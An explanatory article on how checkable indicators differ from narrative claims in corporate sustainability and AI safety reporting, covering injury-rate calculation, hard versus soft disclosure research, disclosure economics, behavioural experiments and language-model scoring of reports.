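# Checkable indicators and narrative claims in corporate impact and safety reporting

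## What narrative claims and indicators are

In corporate impact and safety reporting, companies publish accounts of how their business affects people and the environment, and how they protect workers, customers and the public from harm. Large companies have done this for decades in sustainability reports, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now publish similar documents about the dangers of their models. The law requires some of this reporting, and companies publish much more voluntarily. Investors, regulators, employees and people who live near a chemical plant all use these reports, and most of them cannot inspect the companies' operations themselves.

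Nearly all corporate impact and safety reports mix prose with measurements. A narrative claim is a prose statement about conduct, impact or safety that nobody has tied to a defined measurement, such as "Safety is our first priority." An indicator is a defined measurement that a company reports as a number, a category or a yes/no fact, such as a recordable injury rate of 1.2 for the year.

The sentence covers a lot, from machine guards and maintenance budgets to the treatment of a worker who stops the line. It is also very hard to prove false, because after a bad accident the manufacturer can still say that safety came first and something went wrong anyway. The rate covers only injuries and illnesses that meet a legal test, but someone with the right records could show that it should have been 1.9.

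### How the injury rate works

The usual American formula appears in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm’s Incidence Rate for Safety Management*, a guide for employers:

injury rate = (recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000) ÷ hours worked by all employees

A hundred people who work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks put in 200,000 hours, so the rate is roughly the number of cases a year per 100 full-time workers. If the manufacturer had 12 recordable injuries in 2,000,000 hours, its rate is 12 × 200,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 1.2.

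The arithmetic is simple, and what the rate measures depends mostly on the rules for counting cases and hours. The employer takes the number of cases from its log, kept on a form from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. It adds up three columns: cases with days away from work, cases in which the worker moved to another job or to lighter duties, and other recordable cases. All three cover only nonfatal cases, so a death does not raise the rate as the Bureau calculates it. The hours are those actually worked, excluding paid holidays and sick leave. An employer with no record of actual hours for salaried staff may estimate them from work schedules or at eight hours a day.

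The rate depends on the rules for calculating it. The manufacturer's 12 injuries give a rate of 1.2 per 200,000 hours, or 6.0 per million. If a clerk wrongly leaves 200,000 hours of paid leave in the denominator, the 1.2 drops to about 1.1. The formula can also give rates for narrower groups of cases. The Bureau's worked example is a fictitious maker of construction machinery with 200 employees, 7 cases and 400,000 hours, which gives a rate of 3.5. Only 3 of the 7 cases led to time off, a transfer or restricted duties, and the rate for those is 1.5. Since other firms follow the same rules, the company can compare its rate with theirs. In the Bureau's table, its 3.5 is below the average of 6.5 and the median of 4.9 for establishments of that size, but well above the best quarter's rates of 1.9 or less.

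### What makes a claim checkable

A claim is checkable if an outsider with stated access could find it to be false by a stated procedure. That takes five things:

1. A defined subject. The injury rate is about the manufacturer's employees. "Safety" could be the safety of employees, contractors, customers or the town.
2. A measure, meaning the property that somebody counts or observes. Here it is recordable cases per 200,000 hours.
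3. A protocol, meaning the rules that turn events into the reported result: which cases are recordable, which hours count as worked, what to do when records are missing.
4. A boundary, which is the rule for which sites, activities, models or periods a reported number covers. A rate of 1.2 for every plant in 2025 is a different claim from a rate of 1.2 that leaves out the foundry the company bought in June.
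5. Access to the evidence. For the injury rate this is the log and the payroll records.

"Safety is our first priority" has none of the five. A reader cannot even tell what safety is supposed to come ahead of.

Whether someone can check a number depends on their access to the records behind it. An inspector who can open the log and the payroll can recompute the 1.2 in an afternoon. A member of the public who has only the printed figure has to trust either the company or an accountant the company has hired to examine the figure (a service called assurance, which comes in stronger and weaker grades). A checkable claim can still be false. The manufacturer's clerk may have left injuries out of the log, and checkability means only that somebody could find this out.

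The measure also has to support the claim a company bases on it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, proposes three questions to check this: what is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match? The brief distinguishes a criterion, such as arithmetic accuracy, which can be measured directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which is abstract and cannot. A good arithmetic score supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator but is very weak evidence that it is intelligent. The injury rate is likewise a criterion and safety a construct, so the two do not match when the manufacturer offers its 1.2 as proof of the opening sentence.

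### Form and checkability

Numbers can often be checked and prose often cannot, but the exceptions matter because a company can make a vague claim look rigorous by putting a figure in it.

| | An outsider could find it false | No outsider could find it false |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Our recordable injury rate in 2025, for all plants and under OSHA's rules, was 1.2," with the log open to an inspector | "Our programmes improved 3 million lives" |
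| Prose | "We shut the Leeds foundry on 3 March after an inspector found a cracked crane hook" | "Safety is our first priority" |

The 3 million figure has no counting protocol. The company has not said whether a person who received a leaflet counts, or whether a person who took part in two programmes counts twice. Until it does, no record could contradict the figure, so it is a narrative claim even though it is a number. The sentence about the foundry contains no measurement except a date, but anyone who obtains the inspector's report and the shift records can establish whether the event happened. In both statements in the left-hand column, the company commits itself to specific details.

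### Hard, soft and semi-hard disclosure

Accounting and finance researchers describe the distinction between indicators and narrative claims as one between "hard" and "soft" disclosure, but they do not all define these terms the same way.

Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, built an influential index for scoring what companies publish about the environment. It has 95 items, of which 79 are hard (verifiable) and 16 are soft (non-verifiable), according to *Environmental Performance, Economic Performance, and Environmental Disclosure* (Clarkson, 2012). A company can earn up to six points for its greenhouse gas emissions data: one for presenting the data at all, and one each for comparing it with peers, with earlier periods and with targets, for giving both absolute and normalised figures (such as tonnes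 and tonnes per unit of output), and for breaking the total down by plant, business unit or region. Because the points are given for presenting data, a company could earn all six with incorrect figures.

Bertomeu and Marinovic (2015), in *A Theory of Hard and Soft Information*, apply a stricter test, counting information as hard only if somebody has verified its value and treating forecasts, unaudited statements and press releases as soft. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, writing about financial markets, define hard information by its form. It is quantitative, easy to store and easy to transmit impersonally, and its content does not depend on how it was collected. Anantharaman, Huang and Zhao (2021), in *The Mix of Soft and Hard Information in ESG Reports*, analyse the text of environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports and count quantitative or specific disclosures as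 hard and boilerplate as soft.

The manufacturer's injury rate can be hard or soft depending on the definition. If no auditor has checked it, it is hard under Clarkson's definition because someone could verify it, but soft under Bertomeu and Marinovic's because nobody has. A textual analysis that looks for quantities would probably count the 3 million improved lives as hard. The sentence about the foundry would also count as hard because it is specific, which is a better reason than containing a number. Clarkson's definition is closest to checkability as used above. Counting figures and specific phrases is a cruder method, but researchers can apply it to many reports without investigating each company, which is presumably why they use it. Anyone who reads that a certain share of corporate disclosure is "hard" needs to know which definition the researchers used.

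Targets, which concern the future, can be classified on a finer scale. Moussa, Kotb and Helfaya (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of U.K. Environmental Targets Disclosure*, collected the environmental targets that companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, published between 2005 and 2013. They checked whether each target had a number and whether it had a deadline.

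A target with neither a number nor a deadline is soft. For example, Lloyds Bank undertook in 2008 to "reduce the overall waste created". A target with both is hard. In 2012 the retailer Kingfisher aimed to cut carbon emissions from its store-delivery and home-delivery fleets by 20% by 2020, from a 2010–11 baseline. A target with only one of the two is semi-hard, such as Marks & Spencer's 2006 plan to "reduce store energy carbon emissions by a further 20%", which had no deadline. Under this coding, 20% of the targets were soft, 40% semi-hard and 40% hard.

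Moussa and colleagues also weighted the targets, giving 1 point to a soft target, 2 to one with only a deadline, 3 to one with only a number and 4 to a hard one. They rank the number above the deadline on the principle that "what you can measure, you can manage". That makes sense for a manager but is less convincing for an outsider who wants to show that a company has failed, because a company can never miss a target that has no date. Marks & Spencer could have been working towards its further 20% indefinitely, whereas a promise to produce less waste by 2010, with no figure, would fail if waste had gone up.

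A claim can be in the hard category and still not be checkable. Kingfisher's target has a subject, a measure, a boundary (the two delivery fleets), a baseline and a date. But to test it in 2020, an outsider would also have needed Kingfisher's method for counting carbon and access to the fuel records, and the coding rule requires neither. Moussa and colleagues themselves give an example in which precision is not enough. The United Nations goal to "halt the loss of biodiversity" implies an exact figure, zero, but changes in biodiversity are so difficult to measure that nobody is accountable for meeting the goal.

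### The documents and the standards behind them

Companies have made these statements longest and most often in sustainability reports, which they publish separately or as part of their annual reports. Several bodies have written standards for what a sustainability report should contain.

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes what Brown, de Jong and Levy (2009) call the best-known framework for voluntary reporting of environmental and social performance. Moussa and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 74% of the world's 250 largest companies followed it. But no authority enforces a company's statement that it has adopted GRI (Smirnow, 2020, *Do voluntary disclosure standards work?*), so this is another claim for the reader to check.

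GRI standards cover a company's effects on the world. Two other sets of standards, meant for investors, cover what could affect the company's own prospects. The SASB Standards, written by the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, list topics and metrics for each industry. In 2023, the International Sustainability Standards Board issued IFRS S1, which covers sustainability-related financial information in general, and IFRS S2, which covers climate.

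The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) are legally binding on the large companies within their scope, and cover both a company's effects and its prospects. According to Mondaq's *EU Finalizes Streamlined ESRS And New Voluntary Reporting Standard* (2026), the European Union's revised text appeared on 21 September 2026, enters into force on 10 November and generally applies to financial years from 2027. It cuts the mandatory datapoints, the separate items of text or number that a company has to report, by more than 60%. Mondaq's *CSRD Simplification Takes Shape* (2026) lists a greater focus on quantitative disclosures among the main changes. The new rules also limit the information a large company may demand for its report from suppliers with 1,000 employees or fewer. This reduces the burden on small firms, but may leave less evidence behind some supply chain figures.

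Companies, charities and investment funds use impact reports to describe the good that their products or grants have done, usually with a mixture of stories and totals. No single standard governs these reports.

AI developers publish three further kinds of document. A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, comes out with a model and describes its testing and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. A risk report is a developer's argument about how much risk its current models pose. Test scores tend to appear in the system card, commitments in the framework, and reasoning in the risk report. An outsider would need to know the same five things about a test score as about an injury rate: which version of the model the developer tested, what the test measures, how the developer ran it, which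 attempts counted toward the score, and whether anyone else can repeat it.

### Verifiable claims in AI

The question of how outsiders could check an AI developer predates most of these documents. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) raised it in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, when many technology companies were adopting ethics principles. They observed that such principles are not binding and that people outside a company can rarely tell whether it acts on them. Passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions around aviation, rather than manufacturers' publicity about safety, and AI had little of the kind. Several of the lead writers worked at OpenAI, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

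Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. This is looser than the definition of a checkable claim given above, because it doesn't mention a checking procedure or an outside checker. It is much looser than formal verification in computer science, where the goal is mathematical proof. They expected evidence to make most claims about AI more or less likely, but seldom certain.

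Their main contribution is a list of mechanisms that would let developers back up such claims and let others test them. The institutional mechanisms, which act on people and their incentives, are third-party audits, red-team exercises (in which testers try to make a system fail or to misuse it), bounties for finding biases or safety flaws, and sharing information about incidents. The software mechanisms, which concern particular systems, are audit trails that record how a developer built and deployed a system, research on interpretability (how a model works internally), and machine-learning methods that protect data privacy. The hardware mechanisms are secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for academics' computing.

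Most of these supply one of the five things an injury rate already has. An audit provides access, and an audit trail preserves the evidence an auditor would want. Precise accounting of computing power is a measure with a protocol. Academics with enough computing power of their own can rerun a developer's experiment instead of taking the result on trust.

Brundage and colleagues did not think that verification would be enough by itself. They wrote that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. A developer might also make only verifiable claims and still deserve little trust, because of its values or because it offers no recourse to the people its systems harm.

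## Why companies publish claims that cannot be checked, and why readers believe them

A manufacturer with a good safety record should want people to check it. Yet careful and careless manufacturers both write that safety is their first priority, so readers can't use that claim to tell them apart. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied this situation using simple models in which an informed party chooses what to tell an uninformed one. The models explain fairly well why a company would prefer a vague claim to a number, but less well why anyone believes the claim. Most of the evidence on why people believe it comes from experiments.

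### When words alone carry information

Cheap talk is a message that takes no money or effort to send and that the receiver cannot verify. It can still be informative. When a chemical plant tells its neighbours that a long siren means "stay indoors", they cannot check this in advance, but they have no reason to doubt it because the plant gains nothing by sending them outside.

How much cheap talk conveys depends on how closely the two sides' interests match. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the subject describes the two extremes. If both sides want the same outcome, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by changing only its own part) where the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the messages carry no useful information.

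*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender and a receiver whose interests only partly align. The sender knows a number and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in.

For example, suppose a company's true safety is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Readers want their estimate to be as close to the truth as possible, while the company wants it to be 10 points too high. The company can't credibly report its exact number. At 50 it would claim 60, readers would learn to subtract 10, and it would then claim 70. But it can credibly report a range, for instance by calling itself "adequate" from 0 to 30 and "good" from 30 to 100. Readers who know the ranges will estimate their averages, 15 for "adequate" and 65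 for "good". A company at exactly 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it doesn't care which word it uses. A company at 20 wants an estimate of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully calls itself adequate.

With two words, the dividing line between them is 50 minus twice the number of points by which the company wants to exaggerate. If it wants to exaggerate by 5 points, the line is at 40, and a vocabulary of three words would also work. If it wants 25 points or more, the line drops to zero, so every company calls itself good and readers learn nothing from the word.

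The company at 20 is honest because it doesn't want readers to think it is at 65. Most companies probably would want that. A company that wants the highest possible estimate, whatever the truth, will always choose the most flattering words, such as "Safety is our first priority." People inside a company sometimes have a reason to be candid. A plant manager who wants money for new machine guards, for example, gains by admitting that the old ones are dangerous. Such motives are rarer in published reports.

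Companies also face some deterrents to lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a theoretical paper, describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end, where senders can lie without any direct penalty. At the other end, senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Corporate reports fall somewhere between, because people dislike lying and courts punish some false statements, though courts are much more lenient about vague ones.

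### Why silence should give a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom started the study of the second extreme in 1981 and reached a surprisingly optimistic result. In an example using the same scale from 0 to 100, every company holds proof of its number, can publish that proof for free, and wants the highest estimate it can get.

If readers expect every company to stay silent, they value a silent company at the average, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing its proof. That leaves only companies from 0 to 50 silent, so readers lower their estimate of a silent company to 25. Now the companies between 25 and 50 gain by publishing. The estimate falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a company at zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked in practice, regulators would hardly need to require disclosure, because readers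 would assume the worst about any silent company.

Many companies don't disclose things they could prove, and companies adopted sustainability reporting quickly without reporting much better information. So at least one of the assumptions must be false.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens if some companies have no evidence. Readers can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad number or has no number at all. Take 200 companies, half of them with evidence, and let quality be spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both halves. The 100 companies without evidence have to stay silent, and their average quality is 50. Of the 100 with evidence, those below some threshold *x* also stay silent. There are *x* of them, and their average quality is *x*/2. The average quality of all silent companies is therefore:

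(100 × 50 + *x* × *x*/2) ÷ (100 + *x*)

A company at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing, which earns it an estimate of *x*, and keeping quiet, which earns it this average. Setting the two equal gives:

*x*² + 200*x* − 10,000 = 0

*x* = 100 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 41.4

Unravelling therefore starts as before and then stops. When readers value silent companies at 50, companies with evidence above 50 publish. The average quality of silent companies then drops only to about 41.7, because the 100 companies without evidence still average 50. After another small drop, it settles at 41.4. About 141 of the 200 companies are now silent, and 41 of these are withholding evidence. Those 41 have an average quality of about 21, but readers value them at 41. This hurts the companies that really have no evidence, because readers also value them at 41 when their true average is 50.

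Even a few companies without evidence make it possible for many others to hide weak evidence by staying silent. If *s* is the share without evidence, companies whose evidence falls below 100 × √*s* ÷ (1 + √*s*) stay silent. This threshold is 24 when one company in ten lacks evidence and 9 when one in a hundred does.

Robert Verrecchia had already shown in 1983 that a cost of disclosure also stops the unravelling, even if every company has evidence. If publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points, a company at the threshold *x* gets the same from publishing, *x* − 10, as from silence, *x*/2, so *x* is 20. If only half the companies also hold evidence, the threshold rises to about 52, and a majority of the companies that could prove their quality choose not to.

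### How well this fits real reports

Dye's excuse, that a company may not have the number, is weak for injury rates in the United States. Manufacturers there have to keep a log of injuries, so readers know they have the number and can reasonably treat silence as a bad sign. This suggests that requiring companies only to keep records could also lead more of them to publish voluntarily. The excuse is much more plausible for working conditions at a supplier's supplier, or for the number of lives a programme improved, because nobody outside the company knows whether anyone counted.

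Dye's calculation also treats having evidence as a matter of luck, but real companies decide what to measure. A company that suspects a bad result can skip the test and then truthfully say it has no data. If that is common, companies without evidence are worse than average, and readers should value silence below 41.

Companies also have real reasons not to publish checkable figures. Measuring and auditing cost money, and a precise figure may help competitors or a plaintiff's lawyer. For AI, a detailed account of how testers got a model to assist with an attack could also help attackers. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is protecting a secret or using secrecy as a pretext, which is the same problem Dye described.

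The models also include only one quality, and everyone is looking for it. In a long report that covers dozens of subjects, readers will notice that an injury rate is missing only if they already know it should be there.

### Readers who give silence too much credit

Unravelling also depends on readers treating silence as a bad enough sign. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and another, the receiver, then had to act. The researchers also asked the players what they believed.

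Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback, so withholding it was a sensible response.

On the scale from 0 to 100, a minority of trusting readers can stop the unravelling. Suppose that every company has free evidence, that a quarter of readers assume a silent company is average, and that the rest correctly work out how good silent companies are. Companies below 20 then stay silent. Their average is 10, and three quarters of readers know this, but the other quarter think it is 50, so readers' average estimate of a silent company is 20.

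Feedback is the part of the experiment that matters most for company reports. Receivers who repeatedly find out what silent senders were hiding can learn to distrust them. Someone who reads one annual report never sees the injury rate it omits. Analysts who follow the same industry for years may do better. We can't tell from the experiment how large the error is among such readers.

### Words in place of numbers

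When companies don't give a number, they usually write a sentence instead. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) directly examines the choice between numbers and words. In its first study, 500 senders each knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, and 500 receivers had to guess it. Each sender in the main group wrote one message with a number ("66 percent") and one with a word from a menu ("probable"), and said which they would rather send. Senders sometimes earned more if the receiver's guess was accurate, and at other times if it was high or if it was low.

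Senders chose words 14% of the time when they gained from accuracy, and 25 percentage points more often when they gained from pushing the guess up or down. In a second study, academic researchers described a paper's results to government policymakers. They chose words 13% of the time when they gained from accuracy, and 29 percentage points more often when they gained from making the effect look large.

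Plausible deniability seems to be the main reason for making claims that cannot be checked. Most people in the experiment didn't want to lie outright. In the first study, even senders with a reason to exaggerate gave a number that was within 3 points of the truth, or that didn't exaggerate it, 76% of the time. Words let them exaggerate without quite lying. If the true chance is 57%, "66 percent" is false, but "probable" is defensible and may persuade just as well. Another group of senders chose between an exact number and a range 10 points wide, and they moved to ranges in much the same way, so the attraction is probably imprecision rather than words themselves. Senders were also more likely to use words when the truth was bad for them.

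The senders misled the receivers, whose guesses were 22.7 points higher when their sender wanted a high guess than when their sender wanted a low one. Receivers who were told about the sender's incentive still corrected for it too little. This is evidence against the common view that everybody knows corporate prose is public relations and discounts it accordingly.

A company with an injury rate of 1.9 is in a similar position to the sender with the 57% chance. It can't print 1.2, but it can write that injuries are rare. I expect the direction of the experiment's result to carry over to companies more than its size. A report goes through executives, lawyers and publicity staff, so no single person has to feel responsible for a misleading sentence. A false number is also legally riskier than a vague boast. But the senders still chose numbers most of the time, even when they wanted to persuade,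 so an incentive to exaggerate doesn't make vagueness inevitable.

### What readers remember

Readers may also remember stories for longer than figures. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 985 participants guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each of three imaginary products was positive. For one product they were given a statistic, such as that 4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they were given a single review with a story, such as one about a rude waiter who served a customer stale fish. For the third they were given no information. They guessed immediately and again a day later, and accurate guesses raised their chance of winning $30.

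| | Average effect on the guess at once | Average effect after one day | Share who correctly recalled what they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 27% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 61% |

The effect is how many percentage points a person's guess is from 50%, which is what someone with no information would guess. Recall means remembering whether the information was a story or a statistic and whether it was positive or negative. The statistic had slightly more effect than the story at first and much less a day later. In the published version, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) report that the effect faded by 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

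Graeber and colleagues favour interference as the explanation. Sets of figures are much alike, so people mix them up or can't retrieve them, while a story about stale fish and a rude waiter is hard to confuse with anything else. The gap between statistics and stories grew as the researchers increased the number of products from one to three and then to six. When they asked people to imagine a typical review for a statistic, people retained the statistic better, even though the reviews were invented.

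The experiment does not show that narrative claims in company reports influence readers more than indicators do. Its reviews were chosen at random and participants knew it, whereas a company picks its best stories. Participants were tested after a one-day delay, but an investor who needs last year's injury rate can look it up again. A narrative claim is also different from a story. "Safety is our first priority" contains none of the people or specific details found in the experiment's stories, and boilerplate that appears in every report should suffer from interference at least as badly as a number does. If the result carries over to company reports, it applies to stories such as one about a worker whose life was saved by a new machine guard. A company could use this effect honestly by describing one of its 12 injuries next to the rate of 1.2.

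*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) is a little closer to corporate reporting. Its 1,500 participants judged imaginary companies after reading or watching an analyst's recommendation, sometimes with a story that supported it. For some of the companies, participants then learned that the recommendation was about a different company, so it should have had no effect. A recommendation alone still moved their estimates by about 1 point, and a recommendation with a story moved them by 4.2 points. When the researchers replaced the stories with neutral ones, the difference disappeared. People were also more confident after the false stories, although their estimates were further from the truth.

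Four points out of 100 is a small effect, but it is a reason to doubt that a correction fully undoes a false story, for instance when an inspector later contradicts a company's account of an accident. Nobody in either experiment was reading a real report with money at stake. However, *Who Believes the Hype?* (Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman, 2011) cites findings that the positive or negative tone of a disclosure significantly influences investors' judgments, so wording apparently affects professional readers too.

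### Costly signals

A company that can't prove it is careful may still do something that a careless company would find too expensive. Suppose an AI developer promises to cancel a release if an outside test finds its model dangerous. Cancelling would cost it 100, and being believed to be careful is worth 30. A careful developer has a 5% chance of failing the test, so the promise costs it 5 on average and is worth making. A reckless developer has a 60% chance of failing, so the promise would cost it 60 on average and it does better not to make it. Outsiders can therefore treat the promise as evidence that the developer is careful, even before anyone runs the test.

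If the developer can drop the promise after a bad result and suffer only some bad press, a loss of 10, the reckless developer loses just 6 on average by making it. Both kinds of developer will then make the promise, so it is close to cheap talk.

*Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or fails to keep its word. It takes four kinds from earlier scholarship:

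| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | By losing face or support if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | In the future, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
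| Reducible costs | At the start, though the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Tying hands is the kind of signal closest to a corporate report, and it works only if outsiders can see when the company has broken its word. The promise "We will never release an unsafe model" fails this test because the company can always say that the model it released was safe. If the company instead promises to publish the outside tester's results before every release, anyone can see whether it has done so. This kind of signal still depends on a checkable claim, but the claim is about what the company will do rather than how safe it is, which is usually easier to check.

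CSET is cautious about how well outsiders read such signals. Companies may not think about costs as governments do, some signals are unintentional, and signals sent at the same time can contradict each other. Openness can also conflict with security.

The AI developer Anthropic held back its model Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The brief's case study on private developers of language models treats this decision as an instalment cost. The delay was visible and presumably lost Anthropic some business. But a company whose product wasn't ready would also have waited, so an outsider can observe the cost more easily than the motive.

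A more recent case is stronger. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model's cybersecurity capabilities made a broad release irresponsible, and it gave access only to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. The card's length is not evidence of care, since a reckless company could also write 244 pages. The sales Anthropic gave up are better evidence, and anyone could confirm that the model was not on general sale. But the announcement may have offset some of that loss by advertising an exceptionally capable model to customers and investors, so a developer that cared only about publicity might have accepted the same trade.

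## What company reports contain when their sentences are measured

If vague wording suits companies that want to look good, their reports should contain a lot of it. Having people read thousands of reports to check was too expensive, but researchers have now used software to score more than 200,000 company reports.

### How researchers score a report

The methods differ in detail, but most studies follow roughly these steps:

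1. Collect the documents, extract the text and work out which company and year each one covers.
2. Split the text into sentences. Some researchers use paragraphs or short passages instead.
3. If the study is about one subject, such as climate, discard the rest of the text.
4. Label each sentence. Is it specific? Does it give a quantity? Is it promotional? Does it disclose bad news?
5. Have people label a sample of the same sentences, and compare their answers with the software's.
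6. Divide the number of sentences with each label by the total to get a score for the report, then average the scores by year or by type of company.

Four sentences that the manufacturer might publish show what the fourth step involves:

| Sentence | Specific | Quantitative | Promotional | Bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety is our first priority." | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Our recordable injury rate rose from 1.0 to 1.2 in 2025." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
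| "We shut the Leeds foundry on 3 March after an inspector found a cracked crane hook." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Our programmes improved 3 million lives." | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | No |

If these were the whole report, it would be 25% or 50% promotional, depending on how the coder treats the last sentence.

The labelling software ranges from word lists to large language models. Maibaum, Kriebel and Foege tested four kinds in *Selecting textual analysis tools to classify sustainability information in corporate reporting*, using 75,000 hand-labelled sentences from American companies' annual reports. The word lists varied widely in quality. Large language models did best, though fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) still mattered a great deal.

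Checking the software's answers against people's is slow even when the task is simple. Forster, Keil and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing corporate sustainability with large language models*, needed people to look up 210 figures in European companies' reports, and each took 15 to 20 minutes. They first gave the job to trained students, who kept confusing definitions and units, so two experienced researchers did it instead. A graduate student with experience in the field then repeated the work and agreed with them almost perfectly. People would probably agree less often about whether a sentence is vague, because that takes more judgement than finding a number.

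### Where the scoring goes wrong

The software labels a sentence by its form and cannot check whether it is true. An injury rate gets the same label whether or not a clerk left cases out of the injury log.

Most scores are shares, which can fall while the amount of information rises. If 40 of a report's 100 sentences contain figures, and 60 of the next year's 200 do, the quantitative share drops from 40% to 30% even though the newer report has 20 more sentences with figures. Software that scores only sentences may also miss figures in tables.

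Some researchers also turn percentages into categories. If a report counts as "specific" when more than 40% of its paragraphs are specific, a report at 41% gets the same label as one at 90% and a different label from one at 39%.

*Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (Schmoll and Jatowt, 2025) tested language models on 190 corporate reports, using tasks from the EU Taxonomy, the European Union's classification of sustainable economic activities. The models were moderately good at identifying a company's activities but failed to predict the associated financial figures without worked examples. Their confidence scores were also poorly calibrated, so discarding low-confidence answers would not reliably remove the errors.

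### Fifteen thousand American documents

In *What Do Sustainability Disclosures Disclose?*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) used large language models to analyse more than 15,000 sustainability documents published between 1998 and 2023 by over 2,100 companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest listed US companies. Hajin Kim, a law professor at the University of Chicago, describes the results in more detail in a post, *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose*.

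The researchers measured specificity, quantitative evidence, promotional language and negative news sentence by sentence, and counted tables and figures separately. They call promotional language "fluff" and modelled it on the legal idea of puffery, praise so vague that courts hold no reasonable person would rely on it. An example in Trellis' *More fluff in sustainability reports, study finds* is "Our aim is to be a leader in the industry". A report's fluff ratio is the share of its sentences that are fluff.

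Reporting surged after 2015, and reports became much longer. The average report became less specific, less quantitative and fluffier, although it contained more tables and figures. Quantitative content fell most sharply after 2015.

Part of the trend comes from companies that started reporting later, whose thinner reports worsen the average even if no other company changes what it writes. If 100 companies have a fluff ratio of 10% and 300 new ones join with a ratio of 20%, the average rises to 17.5%. But Kim reports that specificity and quantitative content also fell within companies that kept reporting. The rise in fluff seems to come more from the newcomers, since, according to Trellis, early-reporting companies have published relatively less of it in recent years.

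Some of the missing quantities may have moved from sentences into tables, where readers can compare them more easily. This explains the fall in specificity less convincingly, because an account of why a foundry closed doesn't fit well in a table.

Companies that have reported for longer write more concretely and disclose more bad news, but most of this difference comes from which companies started early rather than from practice. When the researchers followed each company over time and removed the trends that affected all companies, most of the apparent benefit of experience disappeared. The remaining improvement was mostly limited to a company's first few years of reporting, when it used less fluff, added tables and became slightly more specific.

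### What the reporting frameworks changed

Companies rarely drop a reporting framework, and they often follow several. In 2022, more than 80% of the reports that followed GRI also followed SASB. Many companies also follow the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which are meant for investors.

To estimate what happens after a company adopts a framework, the researchers compared the change in its reports with the change at companies that had not adopted it yet. For example, if fluff fell from 20% to 18% at the adopters and rose from 20% to 21% at the others, the estimated difference would be 3 points, or 15% of the adopters' starting level. These were the clearest results:

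| Framework | What became more common after adoption | What became less common |
|---|---|---|
| GRI | Tables | Quantitative sentences, as a share of the text |
| SASB | – | Fluff, and quantitative sentences as a share of the text |
| TCFD | Negative news | Fluff |

Reports from GRI adopters also became less specific, but this result was weaker and did not hold up well in further checks. Kim and colleagues found no consistent evidence that adopting a framework improves reports on the dimensions they measured. They also can't rule out that companies that choose a framework would have changed anyway.

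A framework can be useful in ways that these measures don't capture. Serafeim (2020) found that share prices were more informative for companies that voluntarily disclosed more of the information SASB identifies as important, but not for companies that disclosed more of other sustainability information. Investors may care more about whether a report covers the right subjects than about how many of its sentences contain a number.

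### Rules and standards

Kim explains the overall pattern using the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule says in advance exactly what people must do, such as drive below 50 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as "drive carefully", leaves more to judgement. The expectations that a company publish a report and name a framework are like rules, because anyone can see if it hasn't. Silence on these points is embarrassing, and voluntary pressure worked quickly, much as the theory of unravelling predicts. The expectation that a report be specific and candid about bad news is like a standard. People disagree about what good disclosure looks like, so a company risks less by falling short.

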